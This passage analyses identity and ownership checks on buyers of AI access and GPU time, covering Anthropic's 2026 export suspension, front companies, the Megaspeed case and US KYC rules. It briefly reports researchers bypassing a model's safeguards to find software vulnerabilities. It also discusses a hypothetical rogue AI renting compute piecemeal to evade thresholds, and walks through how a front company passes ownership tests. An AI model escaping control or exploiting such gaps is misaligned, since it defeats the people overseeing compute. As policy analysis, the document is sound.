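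Model developers can still withhold a model from every channel at once. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, customers of the three clouds lost them too. In April 2025, a developer in *OpenAI Non-Announcement* reported that requests also failed when sent through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models. A model developer can cut off a whole channel more easily than one customer within it, because the company running the channel holds that customer's details.

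### The June 2026 directive on foreign nationals

Anthropic's suspension of the two models is the clearest test so far of whether a seller can enforce a rule about who may use a model. On 12 June 2026, three days after the models' release, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the directive required the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign staff. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

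Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, although the directive did not order it to cut off Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

An ordinary ID check would not have solved this. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out that driving licences in most US states don't show citizenship, and foreigners living there on visas can get them. A US passport would have been good evidence, but many Americans don't have one. US export rules also usually treat permanent residents like citizens, so a seller might have had to check immigration papers too. The government never published the directive, so it is hard to say whether permanent residents were exempt.

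Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that the directive's legal basis was most likely the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often sent such letters about chip sales to particular buyers in China, but Just Security found no precedent for one that covered all foreign nationals everywhere.

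Businesses that built products on the models had the same problem with their own users. A company whose app sends requests to Claude may know only its users' email addresses. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to assess users' nationality.

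The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Its letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), said that Anthropic no longer needed a licence even for "deemed exports", meaning the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had already restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations after the government approved this on 26 June.

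Axios reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the concern about foreign nationals, and Anthropic announced no nationality check. The directive had followed a report that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier, an automated filter on the content of requests, that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Controlling what the model would do seems to have been more practical than establishing every user's citizenship.

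The 18 days in June show what happens when a government imposes a nationality rule overnight on a company that has identified only a small fraction of its users. Such a rule might still be workable, because a government that wanted it to last could give sellers months to collect passports before it took effect.

### Privacy and the handling of data

Many users object to giving a software company a picture of their passport and face. Anthropic's policy allows it to collect the identity document, the details on it, a photo or video of the user and "facial geometry templates", according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*. If the templates are stolen, a user cannot change their face as they would a password. State privacy laws may class these templates as biometric data, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's new privacy policy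 collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*.

Persona's involvement intensified the objections. Gizmodo reports that earlier in 2026, researchers found that the firm had been checking people's biometric data against government watchlists, and that Discord, a chat service, dropped its plan to use Persona for age checks. A developer in *OpenAI Non-Announcement* argued that OpenAI's check broke an Oregon law on electronically reading driving licences. That law restricts passing a licence through a device that decodes its stored data, so it may not cover a photograph.

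Anthropic says it asks for the minimum information it needs and doesn't train its models on identity data or share it for marketing. Persona holds the images on its own systems, and Anthropic views them there when necessary, for example to review an appeal. This limits how many companies keep copies, but users still have to trust Persona's security and Anthropic's future decisions.

Those decisions can change quickly. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* said that users' data stayed between them, Persona and Anthropic, and that Persona would delete it in line with Anthropic's limits and the law. By November the page referred to "fraud prevention partners" and had dropped the sentence about deletion. Neither version specified how many days the data would be kept, but both directed readers to the full privacy policy.

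### Wrongful rejection and appeals

Technical faults have locked out honest customers. In the weeks after OpenAI launched its identity check, a developer whose licence photo was blurry found that every attempt to restart the check led to the same expired link. Persona referred another developer back to OpenAI, whose support staff had not answered for days. These complaints don't show how common such faults were. But according to OpenAI help text quoted in *My API key test Null because I can’t validate org*, a later forum thread, "a technical issue" could cause a check to fail and OpenAI did not support retries at the time, so a fault could leave a customer locked out.

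OpenAI now says some customers can retry or appeal, depending on which check they took. Staff still can't override a result, and OpenAI won't explain individual decisions. Anthropic allows several attempts and offers a help form to people who still can't pass, and a separate appeal form to people it has banned.

Strict checks also drive away business. One solo start-up developer wrote in *OpenAI Non-Announcement* that the check, on top of other problems with OpenAI, had persuaded them to line up alternative suppliers.

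### The complaints of Russian passport holders

Anthropic does not offer Claude in Russia, and in October 2026 it appeared to tighten enforcement. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) reported that users in Russia had been losing their accounts since 1 October. In emails to them, Anthropic cited suspicious signals that pointed to a breach of its rules. Those affected included a senior manager at Yandex, a large Russian technology company.

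Later that month, Russians living abroad complained. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collects reports from people who lost access after verifying their identity with Russian documents. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) describes a paying subscriber who lived in New Zealand, where Claude is available, on a four-year visa. The subscriber submitted a Russian passport, and Anthropic immediately suspended the account, two days after taking a payment. Users in Georgia and Armenia told similar stories.

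Tech Times UK found no published rule against Russian citizens and no independent evidence that nationality alone caused the bans. Anthropic had not responded to the specific complaints. If Anthropic asks for ID mainly when an account already looks suspicious, many of the people it asks were already at risk of a ban, whatever their nationality. Some may have been banned for opening their accounts in Russia, since Anthropic's help page in June listed "account creation from an unsupported location" as a reason for bans after verification. Others may work for Russian companies. Anthropic's rule against serving those companies' employees abroad dates from 2025, according to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026).

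Still, a suspension moments after a user submits a passport suggests that the passport contributed, perhaps along with earlier signals. A passport shows citizenship, which is a poor guide to where someone lives or whom they work for. A seller that relied on citizenship to judge these things would exclude many people its rules allow, and a barred company could get around the check by asking an employee with a different passport to sign up. Anthropic explains so little that a user can't tell whether to correct a mistake about their location, their employer or their conduct.

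### Checks that reveal less

A seller could learn what it needs without seeing a passport. Some digital identity documents let the holder disclose one fact, such as being over 18, and prove that the issuing government has vouched for it, without revealing their name or address. A similar system could give each person a different pseudonym at each seller. If someone tried to verify a second account with OpenAI, the company would see the same pseudonym and could enforce its one-account rule without knowing who they were. Credentials that prove only that the holder is a unique human being work on related principles.

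OpenAI and Anthropic currently refuse digital IDs, including mobile driving licences, and neither gives a reason on its help page. Supporting them would take work because governments issue them in different formats, and many customers don't have one. A digitally signed ID could be harder to forge than a photographed card.

These methods could work well for age limits and for restricting the number of accounts per person, and a government could in principle issue a credential that proved only citizenship. But investigators would lose much of the trace that an identity check leaves, because the seller would never learn the customer's name. One compromise is for a separate body to hold the real identity and release it only under a court order.

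## Verifying a company: owners, shell companies and front firms

A passport shows who a person is, but not whom they work for or who is paying. Companies usually sign large GPU contracts, so a seller also has to find out four things, each harder to establish than the one before: whether the company exists, whether the person signing may act for it, who owns it, and who actually controls it.

### What the tests ask

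To confirm that a company exists, the seller looks it up in the official register of the country where it was formed. The entry normally gives a registration number, an address and the directors' names. The seller can then put a director through the same document and face check as any other customer, and ask for proof that the director may sign for the company. A front company with a willing local director will pass all of these checks without forging anything.

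Checking ownership takes more work, because companies can own other companies. The seller has to follow the chain up to the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own the company. Most rules cover only people who own about 25% or more. American banks must identify each person who owns 25% or more of a corporate customer, plus one person who manages it. Britain's register lists people who hold more than 25% of a company.

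Whether someone counts as an owner can depend on how the seller calculates indirect stakes. Suppose a woman owns 60% of a parent company, which owns 40% of the customer. Multiplying the two gives her 24%, just under a 25% threshold. The rules for Britain's register instead attribute the parent's entire stake to its majority owner, which gives her 40%.

If five people each own 20% of a company, none of them reaches the ownership threshold. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the global standard for banks, tells banks to then look for someone who controls the company by other means. If the bank finds nobody, it records the senior manager, so there is always a name on the form, but it may be an employee's.

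Control by other means is the hardest thing to test. A lender who can demand immediate repayment, or a customer who provides all the revenue, may have more say than any shareholder. A shareholder may be a nominee, who holds the shares in their own name but votes as somebody else tells them.

### A chain that passes

Suppose a company called Northgate is based in a country that a GPU seller refuses to serve, and its founder owns all of it. Northgate owns 40% of an investment fund, and twelve unrelated investors own 5% each. The fund owns 45% of Harbour, a company in a country the seller does serve. A local businesswoman owns the other 55% and is Harbour's only director. Northgate lent her the money for her shares, can call in the loan at any time, and is Harbour's only customer. Harbour now applies to rent 200 servers.

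| Test | What the seller finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the company registered? | Genuine papers and an address | Pass |
| Is the director real, and may she sign? | Genuine passport, matching face, full authority | Pass |
| Who owns 25% or more? | The businesswoman, with 55% | She is named |
| Does the founder of Northgate? | 40% of 45% is 18% | He is not named |
| Is Harbour majority-owned from a barred country? | No, only 18% | Pass |
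| Does anyone control it by other means? | Nothing, unless the seller sees the loan and the customer contract | Probably pass |

Nobody in this example has lied about the shares. A 15% threshold would expose the founder, but Northgate could sell its stake in the fund and lose little of its influence, which comes from the loan and the contract. The seller would do better to ask where Harbour's money comes from and who will use the servers.

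The answers would still need judgement, because honest companies can look much the same. CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, earned about 62% of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft, but that alone doesn't mean Microsoft runs it. A seller that rejected every young company with one big lender and one big customer would lose a lot of legitimate business.

### Asking thousands of agents for an anonymous company

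A buyer who wants to stay out of the records entirely needs a shell company whose real owner nobody has written down. International standards require the agents who set up companies to establish who their customers are. To test whether agents do this, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman emailed them asking for confidential companies.

The researchers posed as consultants, with clearance from a university ethics board. Their first published results, in Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2013), *Using Field Experiments in International Relations*, covered 1,264 firms in 182 countries. For *Causes of Noncompliance with International Law* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2015), they emailed 1,793 incorporation services in 177 countries and another 1,722 in the United States. Some emails offered extra money, some mentioned the law, and some came from a customer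 who looked risky. The researchers assigned these versions at random so they could attribute any difference in the replies to the wording.

Across the whole *Global Shell Games* project, 48% of the agents who replied didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% didn't ask for any identity document. Many agents never replied. But a buyer can keep writing to more agents, so a rule that most of them follow does little to stop a determined buyer. If each agent who replies has an independent 22% chance of asking for no document, the chance that at least one of ten will ask for none is 92%.

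*Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, used data from 1,639 firms in 176 countries. It found that firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, complied significantly less than firms in developing countries or tax havens, and that those in tax havens complied most. Incorporation services in the United States, though not law firms, were more willing to supply an untraceable company than those in any other country except Kenya. A seller that is suspicious of a company from the Cayman Islands but relaxed about one from Delaware may be misjudging which is riskier.

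*Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that offering to "pay a premium" reduced compliance, while citing international law had no significant effect overall. Allred and colleagues did find that citing it had an effect among firms in tax havens. When the customer seemed to pose a risk of corruption, fewer agents replied, but those who did were less likely to follow the rules. Some agents evidently avoided suspicious customers, leaving them to less scrupulous agents.

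These experiments are limited because the researchers collected email replies without completing the purchases, so some agents might have asked for a passport later. The first round is also old. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) dates it to 2011 and 2012, before many of today's registers existed.

A shell company needs a way to pay for GPU time, so opening a bank account is a second obstacle. In *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman incorporated a dozen real companies around the world and asked thousands of banks for corporate accounts, varying how risky and how profitable the companies looked. The banks treated risky and safe companies much alike. This casts doubt on the "risk-based" approach that regulators prefer, in which a bank checks the most suspicious customers most closely. GPU sellers have far less practice at these checks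 than banks, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to do better.

### How much crime do bank checks stop?

The record of banking KYC looks very poor if success means taking money from criminals. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. Europol, the EU's police agency, found that EU countries confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014. Ronald Pol estimates in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) that the whole anti-money-laundering system affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and says that compliance costs more than a hundred times what authorities recover.

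Defenders of the system reply that seizures are the wrong measure because they leave out criminals who were deterred from opening an account and those who had to pay for help to open one. If a launderer charges $10 to clean $100, the criminal has lost 10% although the police have seized nothing. Bank records also help convict people of other crimes, which the recovery figures don't include. The estimates of total criminal income are also very rough.

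This reply is correct, but it doesn't show that the unmeasured benefits are large. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar countries with and without KYC, which is difficult because nearly every country now has it. It seems safest to conclude that bank checks make crime harder and create useful records, but don't keep determined criminals out of the banking system.

Discovering a front company late is more useful to a seller of GPU time than to a bank, because rented chips stay in the seller's building, while stolen money can be in another country before anyone notices. If the seller discovers in month three that Harbour is a front for Northgate, it can switch off all 200 servers that afternoon. Northgate keeps whatever it has already produced but loses the servers. This only helps if someone keeps checking the customer after the contract is signed.

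### Ownership registers in 2026

Checking owners would be much easier if governments kept reliable lists of them. In 2022 the FATF reported that 52% of the 120 jurisdictions it had assessed had the necessary laws on beneficial ownership, but that only 9% were applying them effectively.

The United States came close to having the world's largest list of company owners. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, required about 32 million companies to tell the Treasury who owned or controlled them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still have to report, roughly 12,000 by the Treasury's estimate, and they needn't name American owners. A foreign buyer could avoid reporting by forming an American company. Even the original list would have been little help to most GPU sellers,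 since it was open mainly to the authorities and banks.

European registers of company owners have become harder to consult. In November 2022 the EU's highest court struck down the rule that opened them to the public, holding that it interfered too much with owners' privacy. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a "legitimate interest", including journalists and some businesses checking a prospective partner for links to money laundering. EU countries had until July 2026 to put this into national law. A GPU seller worried about money laundering might qualify, but one worried about export controls or a rogue model has a weaker claim.

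Britain's register remains free and open to anyone. For years people could enter almost anything in it. Since November 2025 the government has been phasing in identity checks for directors and the owners on the register. These checks should remove a lot of invented people, but they won't remove nominees, because nominees are real people.

Singapore's company registry, which matters for the Megaspeed case, sells details of a company's directors and shareholders to the public. It also collects the names of the people who control each company, but only government agencies can see those.

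### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic already refused to sell its models in China, Russia and some other countries, but a Chinese company could buy access through a subsidiary elsewhere. On 5 September 2025 Anthropic changed its terms to bar any organisation that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a place it doesn't serve, wherever the organisation itself operates. Anthropic argued that such companies can face legal demands to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use its models to advance a rival's military or AI industry.

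The 50% ownership threshold is easy to state and covers the usual case of a subsidiary that openly belongs to its parent. It would miss Harbour, because Northgate owns only 18% of it. Anthropic's wording is broader, covering organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of a barred country. But Northgate controls Harbour through a loan and a contract rather than its shares, so even that wording might not apply.

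Enforcement depends on Anthropic learning who owns the customer. Its identity check doesn't require organisations to name their shareholders. Anthropic can look up the owners of well-known companies, but for a small private one it probably has to rely on what the customer declares, along with signals such as where people log in. The rule still has some value, since a large company with lawyers may not want to break it knowingly, and Anthropic can close an account as soon as it learns who the owners are.

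The US Commerce Department's Entity List names organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Under the Affiliates Rule, any company at least 50% owned by listed firms is automatically restricted too. BIS, the bureau that runs the list, adds together the stakes of several listed firms, so two with 25% each would be enough (BIS, 2025). BIS suspended the rule for one year from 10 November 2025. Separate rules for advanced chips depend on where a buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

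### Megaspeed

The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, shows that even governments find these questions hard to answer. Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the Singapore arm of a Chinese gaming company. The following account of its owners comes mainly from Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation.

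In March 2023, five months after the United States restricted chip sales to China, 7Road sold Megaspeed to Huang Le Ltd, a firm in the British Virgin Islands. Huang Le, a Chinese businesswoman also known as Alice Huang, controlled that firm and ran Megaspeed. In November 2023 her firm sold Megaspeed to Swiftdata, a new Singapore shell company owned by a Singaporean called Tan Yong Pong. Four days later Megaspeed became an official Nvidia Cloud Partner.

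Within eight months, Megaspeed's listed owner changed from a Chinese company to a Chinese individual and then to a Singaporean, so on paper the company now passed a nationality test. Nvidia said in 2025 that Megaspeed was fully owned and operated outside China and had no Chinese shareholders, and the public records are consistent with that.

Megaspeed's finances looked stranger than its share register. It had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, yet by November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, about 800 times as much. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) reports that its assets grew from $33 million to $3 billion in 2024. *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* (Liang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed's liabilities rose almost as much. Someone was extending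 it an enormous amount of credit, and ownership tests don't cover lenders, even on that scale. Auditors approved Megaspeed's accounts without reservation, but an audit checks whether the figures are fair, not who controls the company.

*Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) has since reported that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, rented chips from Megaspeed, and that a Singapore company owned by Alibaba had a financial arrangement with one of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries. Alibaba's position resembles Northgate's as both lender and customer, though Megaspeed may well have had other lenders and customers. Neither role proves control. Renting chips outside China to a Chinese company was also legal when Bloomberg published its report.

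Other details are suggestive but weaker. Liang visited Swiftdata's registered address and learned that an interior design firm had occupied it for more than four years. The firm's co-founder had never heard of Swiftdata, but the two companies share a company secretary, so the explanation may just be careless paperwork. Alice Huang stopped being managing director in November 2023, yet Megaspeed says she officially left on 30 August 2025, according to The Business Times' *Suspected Chinese spy Alice Huang left Megaspeed in August 2025, firm says* (2026). Megaspeed didn't answer Liang's question about what she did there before she left.

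Investigators have not agreed on a simple account of Megaspeed's ownership. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that works from public records, concluded that the company has a web of ultimate beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China. When Senator Tom Cotton asked for an investigation in October 2025, he described 7Road, Megaspeed's original parent, as a cloud company owned by the Chinese government (Senator Cotton's office, 2025), whereas Bloomberg described it as a gaming company. A salesperson using a form is unlikely to establish ownership more reliably than a senator or a news agency with months to investigate.

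Nvidia was in a better position than most sellers to check. It said it had inspected Megaspeed's data centres several times and found all the chips there. Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China, but it did find mismatches between the number of chips imported and the data centres meant to hold them. In November 2026, the US government revealed that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Also in November 2026, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, and he stepped down on the 12th. Whatever effect the affair had on sales, it is a good reason not to leave such checks to the seller alone.

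The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), and the Singapore police are also investigating. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Swiftdata, four related companies and the Alibaba-owned firm on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say any diversion had occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no court has found that it broke the rules. It has hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance.

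The listing means that American firms need a licence to supply Megaspeed with anything from new chips to spare parts, and the government will deny applications by default. It came three years after Swiftdata bought the company and 17 months after Nvidia reportedly stopped selling to it. By then Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 chips, 85 times the 1,600 needed to run 10,000 instances of a large open-weight model. Megaspeed bought the chips outright, so Nvidia can't switch them off as a cloud company could switch off a rented server. Whether an anonymous or barred buyer can use them now depends largely on how well Megaspeed checks its customers.

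## Legal duties on sellers of computing power to know their customers

In 2023, when Megaspeed nominally passed out of Chinese ownership, American cloud companies had no legal duty to verify customers before renting them advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* pointed out this gap that year and proposed a way to fill it. The US government has since drafted a know-your-customer (KYC) rule but not finished it, attached a KYC condition to some chip exports, and restricted how much computing power foreign data centres may rent to Chinese companies. The trigger for each measure matters as much as its thoroughness, because a buyer who triggers none of them never faces the checks.

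### Egan and Heim's proposal

Under this scheme, a seller would have to investigate any customer whose total use of computing power passed a threshold. The seller would measure use in operations, which it can work out from the chip-hours on its bills without looking at the customer's data. Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold equal to the amount used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models had used that much, so the rule would have affected few customers. The government would review the threshold regularly, since developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power.

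The seller would keep a running total for each customer, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expected this to be rare, because anyone spending tens of millions of dollars normally negotiates with a sales team first.

The checks resemble those a bank runs on its customers. The seller would collect the customer's company registration papers, the names of its directors, and the nationalities, home addresses and identification numbers of its key staff and beneficial owners. It would compare these with government registers, ask what the computing power was for, and find out about anyone the customer planned to rent it to. It would then watch for changes, such as a customer that had said it would run models but seemed to be training one.

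Sellers would report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile to the Commerce Department. Possible warning signs include directors with ties to a country of concern, heavy data traffic to or from one, and funding from an unclear source. Checking the source of funding is a useful addition to an ownership test because it might expose Harbour, the imaginary front company whose owner bought her shares with a loan from Northgate.

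The government could also order a seller to pause or stop serving a customer. Egan and Heim see this as a big advantage of controlling rentals instead of chip sales, because nobody can recall an exported chip. They also want real penalties for sellers that ignore the rules. Between 1972 and 1985, American banks mostly failed to file the reports required by the Bank Secrecy Act, and reporting rose sharply only after regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000.

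Egan and Heim designed the scheme for training and explicitly excluded inference. But a seller that counts chip-hours would count those used for inference too, so a very large inference customer could still reach the threshold. By a common estimate, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A B200 can perform at most about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit format often used for training. The 1,600 B200s needed to run 10,000 instances of a large open-weight model would therefore reach the threshold in about 64 days, if the seller assumed they ran at full speed. A single server with eight B200s would take 35 years.

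The scheme would catch a rogue model that rented 200 servers from one company for a few months, but not one that rented one server from each of 200 companies. If the government had raised the threshold tenfold to keep up with newer models, even the 200 servers at one company would go unnoticed for almost two years.

In a footnote, the paper considers a hypothetical rogue AI model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks computing power to copy itself, and recommends making sure that whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity. This goal is sensible, but a threshold based on GPT-4's training is far too high to achieve it.

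### The 2024 Commerce proposal

The US government's know-your-customer proposal came from two presidential orders. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 in January 2021 in response to foreign hackers who rented American servers to attack American targets. The order required the Department of Commerce to propose rules making cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers (Department of Commerce, 2024). President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added concerns about AI. The department published a proposed rule covering both orders in January 2024.

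The rule reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* would apply to American sellers of "infrastructure as a service", meaning computing resources on which customers can run software of their choice. This definition clearly includes GPU rental. It probably excludes a model API, because the customer can use only the model the seller provides. The rule sets no minimum size, so it would apply to a free trial of a basic server as well as to a large cluster of GPUs.

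Each seller would have to write and follow a customer identification programme. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would collect:

- the customer's name, address, email address and phone number
- the places where the customer will use the service
- the means of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet
- the internet addresses used to reach the account
- the names of any beneficial owners, meaning people who own at least 25% of the customer or exercise "substantial control" over it.

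The seller would then verify the customer and its owners, using documents, other evidence or both, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who they were. American banks follow the same standard. The seller would need a procedure for customers it couldn't verify, which might mean refusing them, restricting their accounts or monitoring them more closely. It would have to keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used. Every year it would send the department a certificate that included the number of foreign accounts it had not verified.

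None of these requirements would apply if the customer and all its beneficial owners were "U.S. persons", which include American citizens, permanent residents, companies formed under American law, and anyone physically in the United States. A Delaware company with a foreign owner would not be exempt, but it would be if a willing American acted as its owner instead. Sellers would also have to ask Americans some questions to find out which customers were foreign.

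The proposal covers resellers more thoroughly than Egan and Heim's does. An American seller would have to ensure that its foreign resellers ran their own identification programmes. If it knew that a reseller had failed to fix a problem, it would have 30 days to end the relationship. Resellers in the United States would also need programmes, but they could adopt their supplier's.

Sellers would also have to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department would define such models in more detail later. Sellers would not have to report a foreign customer who only ran such a model, even though most of the harm from a finished model comes from running it.

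The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issued the proposal, justified it by noting that other industries already have KYC rules to deal with fraud, theft and the financing of terrorism. The proposal would also let the department impose "special measures" restricting access for foreigners who used American servers for cyberattacks. The checks themselves would pose little risk to most foreign customers, since the rule was mainly meant to identify them, not refuse them.

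The department does not appear to have finished the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted, in an entry based on a March 2025 copy of the text. President Trump's revocation of Order 14110 in January 2025 removed the basis for the reports on training. It did not affect his own 2021 order, so the department could still finish the part about identifying foreign customers.

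### Objections to the 2024 proposal

Internet companies objected to both the reports on training and the identity checks. i2Coalition, a trade group for these companies, argued in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that sellers should be able to rely on what customers certified about their AI models. This is a reasonable request, since a seller of GPU time normally can't see the customer's model. A customer with something to hide can sign a false certificate, but prosecutors could then charge the customer for the lie, and a seller that had good reason to doubt the certificate might still be liable.

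The same comments asked for clearer guidance on an exemption for sellers with a good programme for preventing abuse. The exemption was the government's main answer to complaints about cost, but it would have been hard to get. A seller would need approval from its board or a senior manager, staff training, and regular updates to its list of warning signs. Before granting the exemption, the Commerce Department would consult the Defense Department, the Attorney General, the Department of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence. A large cloud company could manage this, but a small hosting company with thousands of cheap foreign accounts might stop serving foreigners instead. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* warned that violations could bring steep penalties, although the office in charge had done relatively little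 enforcement until then.

Some customers would also leave for foreign sellers that asked fewer questions. The American government has some influence over those sellers because most of them want American chips. But many of the customers covered by the proposal don't need AI chips, and a business renting an ordinary web server can easily find one outside the United States.

The privacy objection is that thousands of companies would hold records linking foreigners' names to their addresses, payments and internet connections. A journalist or dissident may have good reason to rent a server under a false name. The proposal would have required sellers to limit access to the records, and it suggested encryption as one way to do this. Such limits would help protect the records from thieves and curious employees, but they wouldn't stop the American government from obtaining them, because one stated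 purpose of the rule was to make it easier for law enforcement to request them.

The proposal would have covered millions of small foreign customers but exempted an American company that rented 10,000 chips, so it would have done little about large inference capacity for the number of people it affected. A rule with a size threshold and no exemption for Americans would cover far fewer people and more of that capacity.

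### The KYC condition for chips sold to China

A narrower know-your-customer duty did take effect in January 2026. Until then, the US government had normally refused licences to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that policy with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and limited memory speed. The H200 and AMD's MI325X are below both limits.

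To qualify for this review, the exporter has to show that the Chinese buyer will use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter sends BIS a description of the procedures and a list of every intended remote user with ties to China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. A user has such ties if it is located in one of these places or if the company at the top of its ownership chain has its head office there. The application must also explain how the data centre will manage and limit what its customers do, and the rule explicitly mentions inference as well as training.

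This is the most specific KYC requirement in any American measure now in force. Oddly, it means the US government demands more identity checks from a Chinese data centre renting out H200s than from an American one. The condition applies only to Chinese companies that want the chips, and BIS expected just 100 more licence applications a year. BIS promises to confirm what applicants tell it, but American inspectors will probably find this difficult inside China. The condition also targets military users, weapons programmes and companies on the Entity List, so an ordinary business outside those groups can be an approved customer.

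### The November 2026 rule on remote access

For years, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could legally rent them in another country. BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules, and it repeated this view in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that a company exports something when it ships a chip or sends software abroad, but not when it lets a foreigner use a machine that stays where it is.

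The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026 by adding section 744.24 to the export regulations. The rule restricts the export of a chip according to who will end up using it, but still doesn't treat renting out the chip as an export. The rule uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, as a presidential order now requires.

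A supplier that wants to ship Nvidia chips to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, now needs a licence if it knows the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. If the data centre starts serving such companies later, its owner or operator needs the licence. BIS considers each application individually, so the rule restricts this business without banning it. Recommendation systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, are exempt.

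American export law defines knowledge broadly. A company counts as knowing something if it is aware that it is highly probable, or if it deliberately ignores the evidence. But a supplier that investigates properly and is deceived by its customer may not have the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement. Under the rule, chip exporters and data centres are therefore expected to carry out "robust due diligence", including on direct and indirect ownership or control.

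Whether the rule covers a company depends on where the company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, not on the nationality of its employees or owners. A Singaporean company wholly owned by a Chinese citizen living in Singapore would not be covered, but a British subsidiary of a Chinese company would be. The rule also covers computing power provided indirectly, or "for" a Chinese company, so putting a front company's name on the contract doesn't make the rental legal.

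A data centre already serving such companies above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If it continues to serve them without one, it may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule also contains contestable statements about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. Data-centre operators that relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014 have good reason to object.

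The rule's second part would affect a company like Megaspeed more directly. Suppliers now need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. The US government would therefore have a chance to investigate a Singaporean company before it could import billions of dollars' worth of chips.

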